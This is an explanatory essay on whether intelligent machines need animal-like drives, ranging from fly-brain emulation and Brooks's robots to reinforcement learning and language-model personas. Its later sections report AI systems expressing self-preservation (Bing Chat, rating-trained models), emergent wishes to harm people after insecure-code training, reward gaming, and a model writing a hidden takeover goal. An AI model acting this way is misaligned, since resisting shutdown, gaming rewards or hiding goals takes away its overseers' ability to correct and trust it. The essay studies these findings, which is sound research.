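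A simple model of a neuron shows why the missing numbers matter. Incoming current raises the cell's voltage, which constantly leaks away, and the cell fires and resets if the voltage reaches a threshold. Below the threshold,

τ dV/dt = −V + RI

where V is the voltage above its resting level, I the current, R the cell's resistance and τ a constant that sets how quickly it responds. Under a steady current, V climbs towards RI. If RI is 10 millivolts, a cell with a threshold of 9 millivolts fires again and again, but a cell with a threshold of 11 never fires. Both cells would look the same on a wiring diagram.

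*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes a 2024 model of the fly brain by a Berkeley group. The group took the wiring from a map of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. It set the strength of each connection by counting synapses, and inferred the type of connection from another model's predictions of the chemical each synapse releases. But it gave every neuron the same threshold, resistance and response time, because nobody can measure these for each cell.

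The model still made useful predictions. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through several intermediate cells to MN9, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis. A real fly makes the same movement when it touches something sweet. The model also predicted that activating certain intermediate cells would trigger the movement without any sugar. The researchers tested its predictions by using light to activate the cells in live flies, and some held while others failed. The wiring evidently provides a good deal of information about a short path from taste to movement.

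A wiring diagram provides less information about motivation. A hungry fly extends its proboscis more readily than a fed one, although its wiring is much the same, because signalling chemicals have changed how its circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still omit this chemical adjustment, known as neuromodulation. Nobody has the measurements needed to include it, so today's digital flies lack much of the mechanism behind hunger and fear.

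In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a fly body in a physics simulator. Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded that such claims need careful definitions and agreed tests. Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) made a weaker claim, calling the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". The video alone is weak evidence of emulation, because a lifelike walk may come as much from the engineers' model of the body as from the copied wiring.

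Real flies do not control everything from the brain either. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that includes connections between the fly's nervous system and the rest of its body. The map suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that an emulation would need only the brain and some parts of the body. That may still be right, but the map gives modellers more parts to consider.

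### The drives in a full copy

On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, a successful emulation of one person would keep most of that person's memories and skills. It would also keep the person's temper, loyalties and fear of death, because these depend on the same brain. If told it was about to be switched off, the emulation would plead or bargain much as the original person would, whether or not it was conscious.

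The emulation would not need to eat, however. Hunger depends partly on signals from the body, so the engineers would have to choose which signals the simulated stomach sent. They could make the emulation permanently hungry or full without affecting its electricity supply. A copy of the whole brain would therefore keep an animal's drives without the self-maintenance they evolved to support.

The main attraction of emulation is that it lets engineers copy a brain without understanding it. But they would need to understand a good deal about it to remove one drive cleanly, for example if an operator wanted to remove the fear of death and keep the skill at mathematics.

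Some people want AI modeled on the brain to have human motives. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with a humanlike architecture would be easier to align with human values. Schons began with a similar hope but has become less certain as other kinds of AI have advanced quickly.

### Hawkins's neocortex without the older brain

The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the brain and the largest part of the human brain. In *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hawkins argues that engineers should discover the principles of how it works and use them to design intelligent machines. This would copy the neocortex's design but not any person's memories.

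In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins attributes hunger, fear and similar drives to older parts of the brain. He says the neocortex learns a model of the world that has no goals of its own, much like a map that either an army or a tourist could use. He concludes that a machine built on neocortical principles would not care about its own survival unless somebody gave it a reason to.

His theory develops a proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who thought that mammalian intelligence came from many copies of one basic circuit, the cortical column. According to *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), each column in the theory is a partly independent system that learns through movement. For example, as a fingertip slides over a mug, a column could combine the sensations at different positions into a model of the mug's shape. Several columns, each receiving input from a different finger,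 could identify the mug faster than one.

The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of this work, has built software called Monty. Its basic unit is the learning module, modelled on a cortical column. Each module learns from a moving sensor and exchanges information with other modules in a common format, whichever sense the data come from. Published tests have mainly involved recognising household objects and working out their orientation. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty as a simple, first-generation implementation of principles that should apply to any subject and at any level of abstraction. These tests are far from demonstrating general intelligence, so Monty does not yet show that a neocortical design can achieve it without drives.

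Monty has no animal drives such as hunger or fear, but it relies on movement. The sensor can move through a virtual world, so the system doesn't need a physical body, but it still needs a way to choose where the sensor goes next. If the object might be a mug or a bowl, a sensible rule would send the sensor to where a mug's handle would be. That rule gives the system a small goal, which is to identify the object.

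### Byrnes's argument that a learner needs steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*), accepts much of Hawkins's picture but not his reassurance about safety. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, has circuits that evolution specified. It controls innate reactions and sends the learning subsystem rewards, which determine what the animal learns to pursue. A human cortex and a squirrel cortex may learn in similar ways, but the squirrel's steering subsystem rewards it for burying nuts.

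An animal cannot rely on its cortex for everything. Mice, for example, innately tend to run from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it is often a bird. Evolution could not connect this response to a bird detector in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genes cannot specify in advance which of its cells will come to respond to birds. Instead, the mouse has a second visual system in its brainstem, with a built-in detector for expanding dark shapes. An engineer who copied only the cortex would leave out both this detector and the mouse's motivation to run.

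Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone might have no motives, but he points out that nobody plans to build only a cortex. A useful machine has to do something, so its builders will add a source of motives, and safety will depend on what they add. He thinks general intelligence probably requires an innate drive for curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language. Without that tendency, a curious machine might spend all its time studying something like the shapes of clouds.

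Most human drives seem unnecessary for intelligence. Byrnes notes that some people with very unusual social instincts, including high-functioning sociopaths, understand the world well and carry out elaborate plans. Builders could therefore leave out compassion, hunger and the fear of spiders, and substitute drives that no animal has had. Byrnes gives the example of a reward for increasing the balance of a particular bank account, which might work well until the machine became capable enough to hack the bank.

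Byrnes's prediction that builders will add motives is more convincing than his claim that intelligence requires them. Language models learn a great deal in pretraining without any reward for curiosity, because people have already done the exploring and written down what they found. A machine needs some way of choosing where to look if it has to gather its own data, but it may not need one if others supply good data. Byrnes is also tentative about which drives are essential.

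### What the neuroscience supports

Both accounts get some support from recent surveys of brain cells. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review atlases of the mouse brain that classify cells by the genes they use. The cortex contains a huge number of neurons, but its regions mostly repeat the same types. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep structures have fewer neurons and far more variety. Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law,

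T ∝ Nᵇ

where T is the number of cell types and N the number of neurons. In the learning subsystem b is below 1, so a region with twice as many neurons has less than twice as many types. In the steering subsystem b is above 1, and the number of types more than doubles.

Mountcastle and Hawkins would expect the repetition in the cortex. This repetition also suggests how the cortex of human ancestors could double in size relative to that of chimpanzees in only six million years, since evolution could make more copies of an existing circuit. The variety in the deep structures fits Byrnes's view that they contain many specific innate rules. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order while the animal is not breathing in.

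Stimulation experiments provide more direct evidence about motives. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem can produce thirst, itch or nausea. Human patients have reported despair, shame and extreme generosity during electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. The generosity is evidence against the view that noble motives come from the neocortex and brutish ones from older parts of the brain. Chen and Macosko also attribute compassion and curiosity to the steering subsystem. They reject Hawkins's labels of "old" and "new" because the ancestor of all vertebrates already had both subsystems and even flies have a region for learning.

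Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it credits Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so it does not independently confirm his theory. The number of cell types in a region also doesn't show what those cells do. The brainstem might need many cell types just to control breathing and swallowing, even if it played no part in training the cortex.

### What a partial copy leaves to the designer

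Engineers can also copy a proposed function of the brain without copying any region. According to global workspace theory, specialised parts of the brain compete to put information into a small shared store, where all the others can use it. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* reports that a team including researchers from the company Araya found the hallmarks of such a workspace in Perceiver, a Google DeepMind model for combining text, images and sound, although nobody had designed it as one. Stanley Franklin, who tried to build a conscious computer based on this theory, thought a conscious agent would need "kind of a life". He may have been right about consciousness, but a machine can evidently share information among its parts without a life of that kind, since Perceiver has neither drives nor a body.

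A partial copy therefore need not include hunger, an innate fear of death or a natural body. Any steering system its designer adds can be very simple. Chen and Macosko give the example of the chess program AlphaZero, whose reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. All its strategy develops from that rule, which has nothing to do with staying alive. A more capable machine might still acquire self-preservation as an instrumental goal, even if its designer left out every animal drive.

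The designer's choice also affects how the machine treats people. Hawkins would leave out the older brain because it produces fear and aggression, but if Byrnes, Chen and Macosko are right, it also produces compassion. A company that copied the cortex and added a reward for profit would get a machine with neither a person's fear of death nor a person's reluctance to hurt others.

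## Building an artificial animal that learns from reward

Engineers can also imitate animals without copying their brains. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began building simple artificial creatures that could function in an ordinary room, and hoped to work up from them to human intelligence. Researchers in reinforcement learning also model their machines on animals, but they let the machines learn how to behave by trial and error.

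### Brooks's robots

Most mobile robots of the time built an internal model of their surroundings and planned a route through it, which was very slow. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks recalls a Stanford robot of 1979 that took about 15 minutes to move one metre, so slow that moving shadows confused it. Insects move around much better with very few neurons. Brooks concluded that evolution must have started with simple connections between perception and action, and he decided to start there too.

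Brooks built his control systems in layers, each linking sensors to motors. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how this worked in his first robot, Allen. The bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle. The push weakened with the square of the distance, so a chair leg half a metre away pushed sixteen times as hard as one at two metres. The second layer chose a new random direction about every ten seconds, and the third found distant places and steered towards them. A higher layer could override a lower layer's choice of direction, but the obstacle avoidance kept running, so Allen could cross a room while dodging anyone who walked in front of it.

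Herbert, a later robot, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. The modules that produced its behaviour exchanged no messages. One of them drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can. When the arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped, it began to reach, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in Herbert's hand, it took that can too, because it had no plan that the interruption could disrupt. Brooks's slogan for this approach was "the world is its own best model". A robot that checks its surroundings often enough has less need for an internal model of them, which may be out of date.

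Some of the results looked surprisingly like animal behaviour. Squirt, a robot weighing about 50 grams, stayed in dark corners. After a sharp noise and a few minutes of silence, it moved towards the source of the noise and then searched for a new dark place nearby. Its whole program was 1,300 bytes of simple rules about light and sound, though an observer might have called it timid but inquisitive.

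Brooks argued for starting with such creatures because evolution had spent so long on them. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that the hard part was moving about and reacting to a changing world, and that language and reasoning were "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

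But evolutionary time is a poor measure of difficulty, because language was not a goal of evolution and may have appeared late for reasons other than difficulty. Language models have since learned to write, and to reason to a useful degree, without a body. A machine evidently doesn't have to master movement first, although these models learned from text written by people with bodies.

### Where the approach stalled

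Brooks's robots never progressed from insect-level to human-level intelligence. In 1990 he listed several unsolved problems, including how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to work together and how to automate the design of new ones. His team had to design each behaviour by hand, which is practical for a robot that collects cans but not for one meant to do almost anything.

Critics also accused him of banning internal models altogether, which would have ruled out much planning. In a passage reproduced in the historical article *Intelligence without Representation*, he calls this criticism invalid and says he allowed partial models of the world. One of his robots, Toto, built a map. It assigned a small piece of its control network to each landmark it found, linked the pieces for neighbouring landmarks, and used the links to find its way back.

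The approach did very well commercially. MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019) traces the Roomba vacuum cleaner to an idea Brooks had in December 1984. By 2018, according to Brooks, his approach had led to more than 20 million robots in people's homes, and a descendant of his method controlled characters in two thirds of video games. When people outside the field complained to him that researchers had promised superintelligent robots and delivered vacuum cleaners, he replied that it was a work in progress. On his rough scale of ability, he gave a human child 600 points and each of the four main approaches to AI, including his own, eight or nine. Those scores predate modern language models, so his low score for neural networks needs revising, but he had little reason to underrate his own robots.

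### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Reinforcement learning addresses one of the problems on Brooks's list because the machine develops its own behaviours. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field and a Turing Award winner, thinks it is also the right account of intelligence. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he describes life as a continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards. He sees intelligence as changing one's actions to increase the rewards in that stream.

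Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top. A squirrel learns by trying things and finding out what happens, without ever receiving examples of the correct action. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, which Sutton considers very different from learning what will happen next. He also denies that predicting text counts as a goal, since the prediction does not change anything in the world.

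The usual objective in reinforcement learning is the expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards after its first, second and third actions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. E means the average over all the chance outcomes possible when the agent follows π. Learning means adjusting π so that J increases. The discount determines how far ahead planning is worthwhile. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value if γ is 0.99, but almost none if γ is 0.9.

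Since the reward may come long after the action that earned it, the agent also learns a value function, V(s), which estimates the discounted reward still to come from situation s. After each step to a new situation s′, the software calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and makes the action more likely if δ is positive, meaning that things have turned out better than expected. Suppose that a chess program earns 1 for a win, that γ is 1, and that capturing a knight raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.7. Then δ is 0.2, and the capture gets some credit long before the game ends. Sutton gives the example of a person who starts a company and may wait ten years for the profit, but feels rewarded by each sign of progress.

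Neither formula includes hunger, fear or survival. Sutton calls the reward function arbitrary. It could be winning for a chess program or nuts for a squirrel. But he wants the agent to keep learning throughout its life, as mammals do but most current AI systems don't.

Patel's best objection is about culture. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. Sutton accepts this but calls it a small addition to trial and error. It may be small in biological terms, but it includes much of what people want from general-purpose AI, such as law and engineering, which other animals don't have. Sutton is more persuasive when he points out that a new employee has to learn the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which no training set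 could have covered. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has replied to Sutton that pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution.

### AlphaZero and the advantage of fixed rules

The best historical evidence for Sutton's position is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. It began with the rules and played against itself, at first more or less at random. For each position, a neural network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search used these figures to look ahead and choose a move. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search results and the outcomes of the games. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

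AlphaZero played better than any human. Silver and Sutton (2025) write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that it also discovered fundamentally new strategies, which changed how people play chess and Go. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, so he is not a neutral judge, but the games are public and strong players have studied them. Sutton, who plays chess, was struck by how long AlphaZero would play on without a piece it had sacrificed for a better position.

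Fixed rules made this possible. A program that knows the rules of chess can simulate the game perfectly and play millions of games without harming anyone when it loses. Each game has a clear result, and by playing itself the program always has an equally strong opponent. A robot learning to care for elderly patients has no perfect simulator, could injure people while practicing how to lift them, and has no agreed score for good care. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones, and say that this is why the field turned to human text.

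Patel also passed on the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, had to be trained separately for each game. The general method therefore produced agents that each specialised in one game. Sutton replied that MuZero's designers had not been trying to make one agent for all the games. But he also said that researchers have no good automatic method for ensuring that what an agent learns in one situation improves its behaviour in others. The lack of such a method is a large gap in any plan for general intelligence.

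### From games to the world

Silver and Sutton propose to close the gap between games and the real world by letting agents act in the real world for months or years and rewarding them for measured consequences. If an expert grades a cake recipe by reading it, the agent learns what experts approve of. The agent can discover a good recipe that the expert would have rejected if its reward comes instead from people who eat the cake and report whether they liked it. A fitness assistant could receive rewards for changes in its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

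A machine that pursued only one such measure would not be much use as a general assistant. The proposal therefore includes a second neural network that chooses which measurements to reward based on the user's request. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, it might choose exam results. This network would then learn over time from how satisfied the user is. Such an agent would learn throughout its life, as an animal does, but its goals would still come from somebody else.

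Measurements can also be misleading. An assistant rewarded for recorded steps would earn the same reward if the user shook the wristband instead of walking. Silver and Sutton think the reward could be corrected when people show signs of concern, before much harm was done, just as people revise a target when they see others gaming it. They concede that this is not guaranteed, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted alone for long periods.

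So far, learning from experience has worked best outside games where software can check the answer. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 proofs written in a language that a computer can verify. It generated another hundred million by trial and error with a proof checker, and in 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the 2025 interview, Patel pointed to language models that had reached gold-medal standard after further reinforcement learning, and to coding agents whose designs increasingly satisfied programmers. Silver has also described a DeepMind system that used reinforcement learning to find a learning algorithm that outperformed human-designed ones.

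The mathematical results suggest that reinforcement learning can take a system beyond the examples it started with. They do not support Sutton's stronger claim that human text is the wrong place to start, because the Olympiad models began with human text and AlphaProof with human proofs. Sutton replies, fairly, that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves, but his claim about general intelligence still lacks an example. Investors seem willing to fund the approach before there is one. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with reported initial funding of around a billion dollars.

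### A Turing test for animals

In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and his co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Jeff Hawkins, proposed an "embodied Turing test" for abilities that Turing's original test, a typed conversation, does not measure. To pass, an artificial animal would have to interact with its surroundings as skilfully as a real one does. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump between trees. Like Brooks, the group thinks human reasoning depends on sensorimotor abilities that evolved much earlier and that many animals share.

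The proposal is useful for roboticists because animals still handle uneven ground and unexpected objects far better than most machines. It is less useful as a test of general-purpose AI, because an artificial squirrel could pass without being able to read, and the test excludes language models that have no body.

Passing the test on a single task would not require animal drives either. A judge who inspected the dam could not tell whether the machine wanted a safe lodge, as a beaver might, or had learned that dams earn points. A longer test would be harder to pass this way, because a real beaver also has to decide when to stop building and eat or flee. A machine that behaved like a beaver for a whole day would need some way of setting priorities, which could be a set of drives or a single reward that covered all of these activities.

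### Whether a learner needs to be curious

Curiosity is a good test of whether learning requires drives, because an agent that never tries anything new cannot discover anything better. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point whenever it visits a kitchen that always has crumbs, and a workshop worth 10 points lies along a corridor it has never entered. If the robot always chooses the best option it knows, it will keep cleaning the kitchen and never find the workshop.

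Engineers can fix this with an exploration bonus, for example by replacing the reward r with

r + β/√N

where N is the number of visits to a place, counting the next one, and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 3 and the robot has been to the kitchen 99 times, another visit is worth 1 + 3/√100, or 1.3 points. The corridor is worth 3 for its novelty alone, so the robot goes in and finds the workshop. The bonus shrinks with every visit, and the robot eventually chooses rooms for their dirt.

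Other bonuses reward surprise, so the agent earns points whenever it fails to predict what comes next. Such an agent may sit in front of a screen of random static, because static never becomes predictable. Sutton suggests rewarding an increase in the agent's understanding of its environment, which would avoid this problem because watching static doesn't improve that understanding.

An exploration bonus looks much like an innate drive, since it is present before the agent has learned anything. But engineers can set the bonus's weight, β, to zero after training and keep what the agent has learned, whereas evolution had no comparable way to turn off an animal's innate drives once the animal had learned from them.

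Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that even the bonus may be unnecessary. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, he distinguishes curious behaviour, such as investigating surprises, from the evolved drive that produces it in people and from the value people place on curiosity for its own sake. An agent with difficult goals probably needs the behaviour, but it could investigate surprises without sharing the human love of discovery, because it reasons that an unexplained one might spoil its plans.

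One commenter on the essay grants that a superintelligent machine could behave curiously through planning alone, but asks how it would become superintelligent. A curiosity drive is an easy way to help a less capable system improve, so the commenter thinks developers will probably build one in. This is a good prediction about training, and it is compatible with Soares's argument, which is about what minds in general require.

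In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that drives appear only where the environment rewards them. A kitten has to play because it must learn to pounce before it needs to hunt, and nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull, whereas a robot cat could leave the factory with a trained network. Curiosity is useful only if the world is unpredictable but learnable, and if the animal can use what it learns, remembers it, and lives long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort. By the same reasoning, an agent with no long-term reward to lose would not learn to protect itself, although it may well learn to do so from other rewards.

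Branwen also lists simpler substitutes for curiosity. An agent can occasionally take a random action, which works surprisingly well. A company with thousands of robots can pool what they learn, or have each one keep acting on a different theory until the theory succeeds or fails. No individual robot needs to be curious, because the fleet as a whole does the exploring.

He cites GPT-4 as a system that does very well without built-in drives, although people had already done most of its exploring. His conditions also fit fairly well with the agents that Silver and Sutton want to build, which would remember, learn and act for years in a changing world. If such an agent had to learn alone, he should expect it to develop something like curiosity, though this would be less likely if agents pooled their experience.

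### The argument that general intelligence needs its own motives

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, takes the opposite view in *Bounded Alignment* (2025). He argues that nobody can foresee everything a useful agent will encounter, so it must set many of its own goals as it goes along. He says even a robot waiter would need autonomy, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue its own goals. He holds that any generally intelligent agent also needs intrinsic drives, including curiosity and, most fundamentally, self-preservation.

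He is right that a waiter needs to improvise. If a customer faints, it should fetch help without waiting for instructions. But fetching help is a subgoal of looking after customers, and the restaurant can set that larger goal. The waiter could also avoid falling down the stairs because a fall would stop it from looking after customers, without any underlying drive to survive. Minai allows the components of intelligence to be implicit, so he might count this as self-preservation. In that case he and Soares would largely agree about the behaviour but disagree about what to call its cause.

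Minai defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. This excludes any machine that works entirely for someone else, which makes his conclusion hard to avoid. His evidence comes from animals, which had nobody to set their goals, so it doesn't rule out a designer providing direction in another way.

He also argues that machines should be more like animals so that people can understand their motives, whether or not intelligence requires it. People can guess why a bee stings or a bird flies away because they too fight back and run from danger, but they might be unable to guess the motives of a machine with nothing in common with any animal. He therefore wants designers to borrow from animal brains, development and drives, and to teach values from the start of training. That might make a machine easier to understand. But if the borrowed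 drives included self-preservation, the machine might resist being switched off, even if its operators understood why.

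## Language models, which imitate human writing

Language models often write as though they had human drives, although nobody builds them in. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) attributes such remarks to the training text. Nearly all the characters who say "I" in that text are humans with vulnerable bodies and limited lives, and a model that continues human dialogue tends to write as they do.

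### From a prompt to a character

To predict a story well, a language model has to work out what the characters want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a pretrained model made by Anthropic, which also makes the Claude chatbots. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he wants it himself. David writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance. That ending is likely only if David is ambitious and Linda doesn't know it, so the model has to keep track of both facts.

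A small change in the prompt can bring in a very different character. Take the prompt "At midnight the technicians came to switch off the computer. It said". Plausible continuations include "Please don't" and "Shutting down". If k stands for the kind of character the computer might be, the probability of a continuation w after the text x is

p(w | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) p(w | k, x)

In an invented example, a prompt leaves a 30 per cent chance that the character is a frightened computer from science fiction, which pleads 90 per cent of the time, and a 70 per cent chance that it is an ordinary office machine, which pleads 5 per cent of the time. The probability of pleading is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 30.5 per cent. If the prompt adds that the computer has locked the doors, the chance of the science-fiction character might rise to 95 per cent, which would raise the probability of pleading to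 about 86 per cent. The computer running the model is in no more danger than before. A real network need not contain an explicit list of characters.

Shanahan and his co-authors compare the model to an improvising actor who hasn't settled on a part. If a person plays Twenty Questions with a chatbot and asks it to think of an object, it doesn't choose one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the player gives up and regenerates the last reply several times, it may name several different objects. (A chatbot that keeps private notes could write down an object at the start.)

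They distinguish these characters from the simulator, which is the network plus the software that draws words from it. A character can have goals and fears, as Hamlet does, but on their account the simulator has none, so Bing Chat's remark did not come from a hidden creature trying to survive.

The role-play account explains where a chatbot's words come from, but those words can still do harm. If a chatbot playing a swindler can send email, its victim can lose real money. Shanahan and colleagues also assert that no conscious entity is present, which may be true, but the role-play account doesn't establish it. They were writing mainly about pretrained models and were unsure how well the account would fit models after reinforcement learning. They cite an experiment by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which some kinds of training on human ratings made models more likely to express a desire for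 self-preservation.

### How later training settles on an assistant

A pretrained model can already act as a rough assistant. Software gives it a transcript in which an assistant answers questions helpfully, adds the user's question, and has the model write the next reply. Marks and colleagues argue that the later training of a chatbot does much the same thing more thoroughly, by refining one of the characters the model can already imitate, which they call the Assistant, and making it the default. They credit the idea to earlier work, including Shanahan's paper.

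Their most interesting evidence concerns the side effects of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would plant a security hole in somebody's program. Suppose that the Assistant starts out 95 per cent likely to be careful and 5 per cent likely to be malicious, and that a careful programmer plants a hole 1 per cent of the time and a malicious one 60 per cent. After one such program, Bayes' rule for updating on evidence puts the probability of malice at

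(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.76

A careful programmer might also write insecure code if a user asked for it, so such code is poor evidence of malice. Researchers found that adding such a request to the training examples prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the code was essentially the same. Marks and colleagues think that treating all later training as an update of this kind goes somewhat too far. But it is hard to see why the request would matter so much if the model were learning only a coding habit.

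Chatbots also have human habits that nobody had an obvious reason to teach them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with a remark about concealing a secret goal, the model continued by writing that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Claude's training very probably didn't reward an interest in them.

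Anthropic writes in *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the argument, that it "wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". This admission is significant, but it applies to a method that begins with human writing, so it doesn't show that every general intelligence would have to resemble a person.

### Looking for the characters inside the network

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that if this account is right, pretrained models should already contain the ingredients of the Assistant. Tests by outsiders are valuable because Anthropic is not a neutral judge of a theory that would make its products easier to understand.

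Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, ran such a test at EPFL, a Swiss university. They had a model continue descriptions of an evil character and of a harmless one, averaged the network's internal activity over each set of texts, and subtracted the second average from the first:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Adding a multiple of the direction v to the network's activity as it writes makes the text more evil. The researchers repeated this for four traits at 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with about seven billion adjustable values. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and directions from the pretrained model still worked on the finished chatbot. The evil trait, which is simple and plentiful online, reached full strength early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

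A second model gave similar results. However, the earliest directions had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones (1 would mean they pointed the same way), so pretraining kept changing them considerably. The experiment is good evidence that these traits begin in pretraining, but it does not rule out that later training adds something, especially since it covered only four traits in fairly small models.

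Something similar seems to be true of emotions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect emotional content from a pretrained model's internal activity as well as it could from a finished chatbot's. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Paper Examines Behavioral Impact of Emotion-Like Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) reports that patterns linked to fear, anger and desperation measurably affect what the model writes, but that this doesn't imply the model feels these emotions. The desperation pattern influences behaviour, as an animal's emotion does, but the model acquired it from text rather than from having a body in danger.

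Models also learn from their training text how an AI is expected to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on differing amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. More text about bad behaviour made the models behave worse, and more text about good behaviour cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

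*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that later training plays a larger part in shaping a model's character. It tested a method that teaches a desired character from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1 per cent on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3 per cent for an ordinary model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference emerged only after further training. A model may therefore learn a character from its pretraining text but show little sign of it until developers train it to adopt that character.

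### Whether anything lies behind the character

The Assistant character is not a very secure default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links it to a direction in the network's internal activity and finds the model's position along that direction "somewhat fragile", since certain prompts and some natural conversations can move the model away from the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe another experiment, in which a chatbot that had to repeat a word such as "company" many times eventually dropped the character and returned to ordinary text prediction, producing text that resembled its pretraining data.

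Marks and colleagues describe several views of the rest of the system. On one, the network is an alien creature with its own goals, and the Assistant is a mask that it could take off. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. On an intermediate view, training might produce a simple mechanism for switching characters. If developers rewarded a chatbot for keeping users engaged, it might change character whenever a user lost interest, and the whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

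One experiment counts against the simplest operating-system view. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the user would give Claude a probability problem, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the experiment, the pretrained model typically chose each outcome about half the time. The finished model's preferences had affected text that was supposed to come from the user, so the model was no longer just predicting what a user would write.

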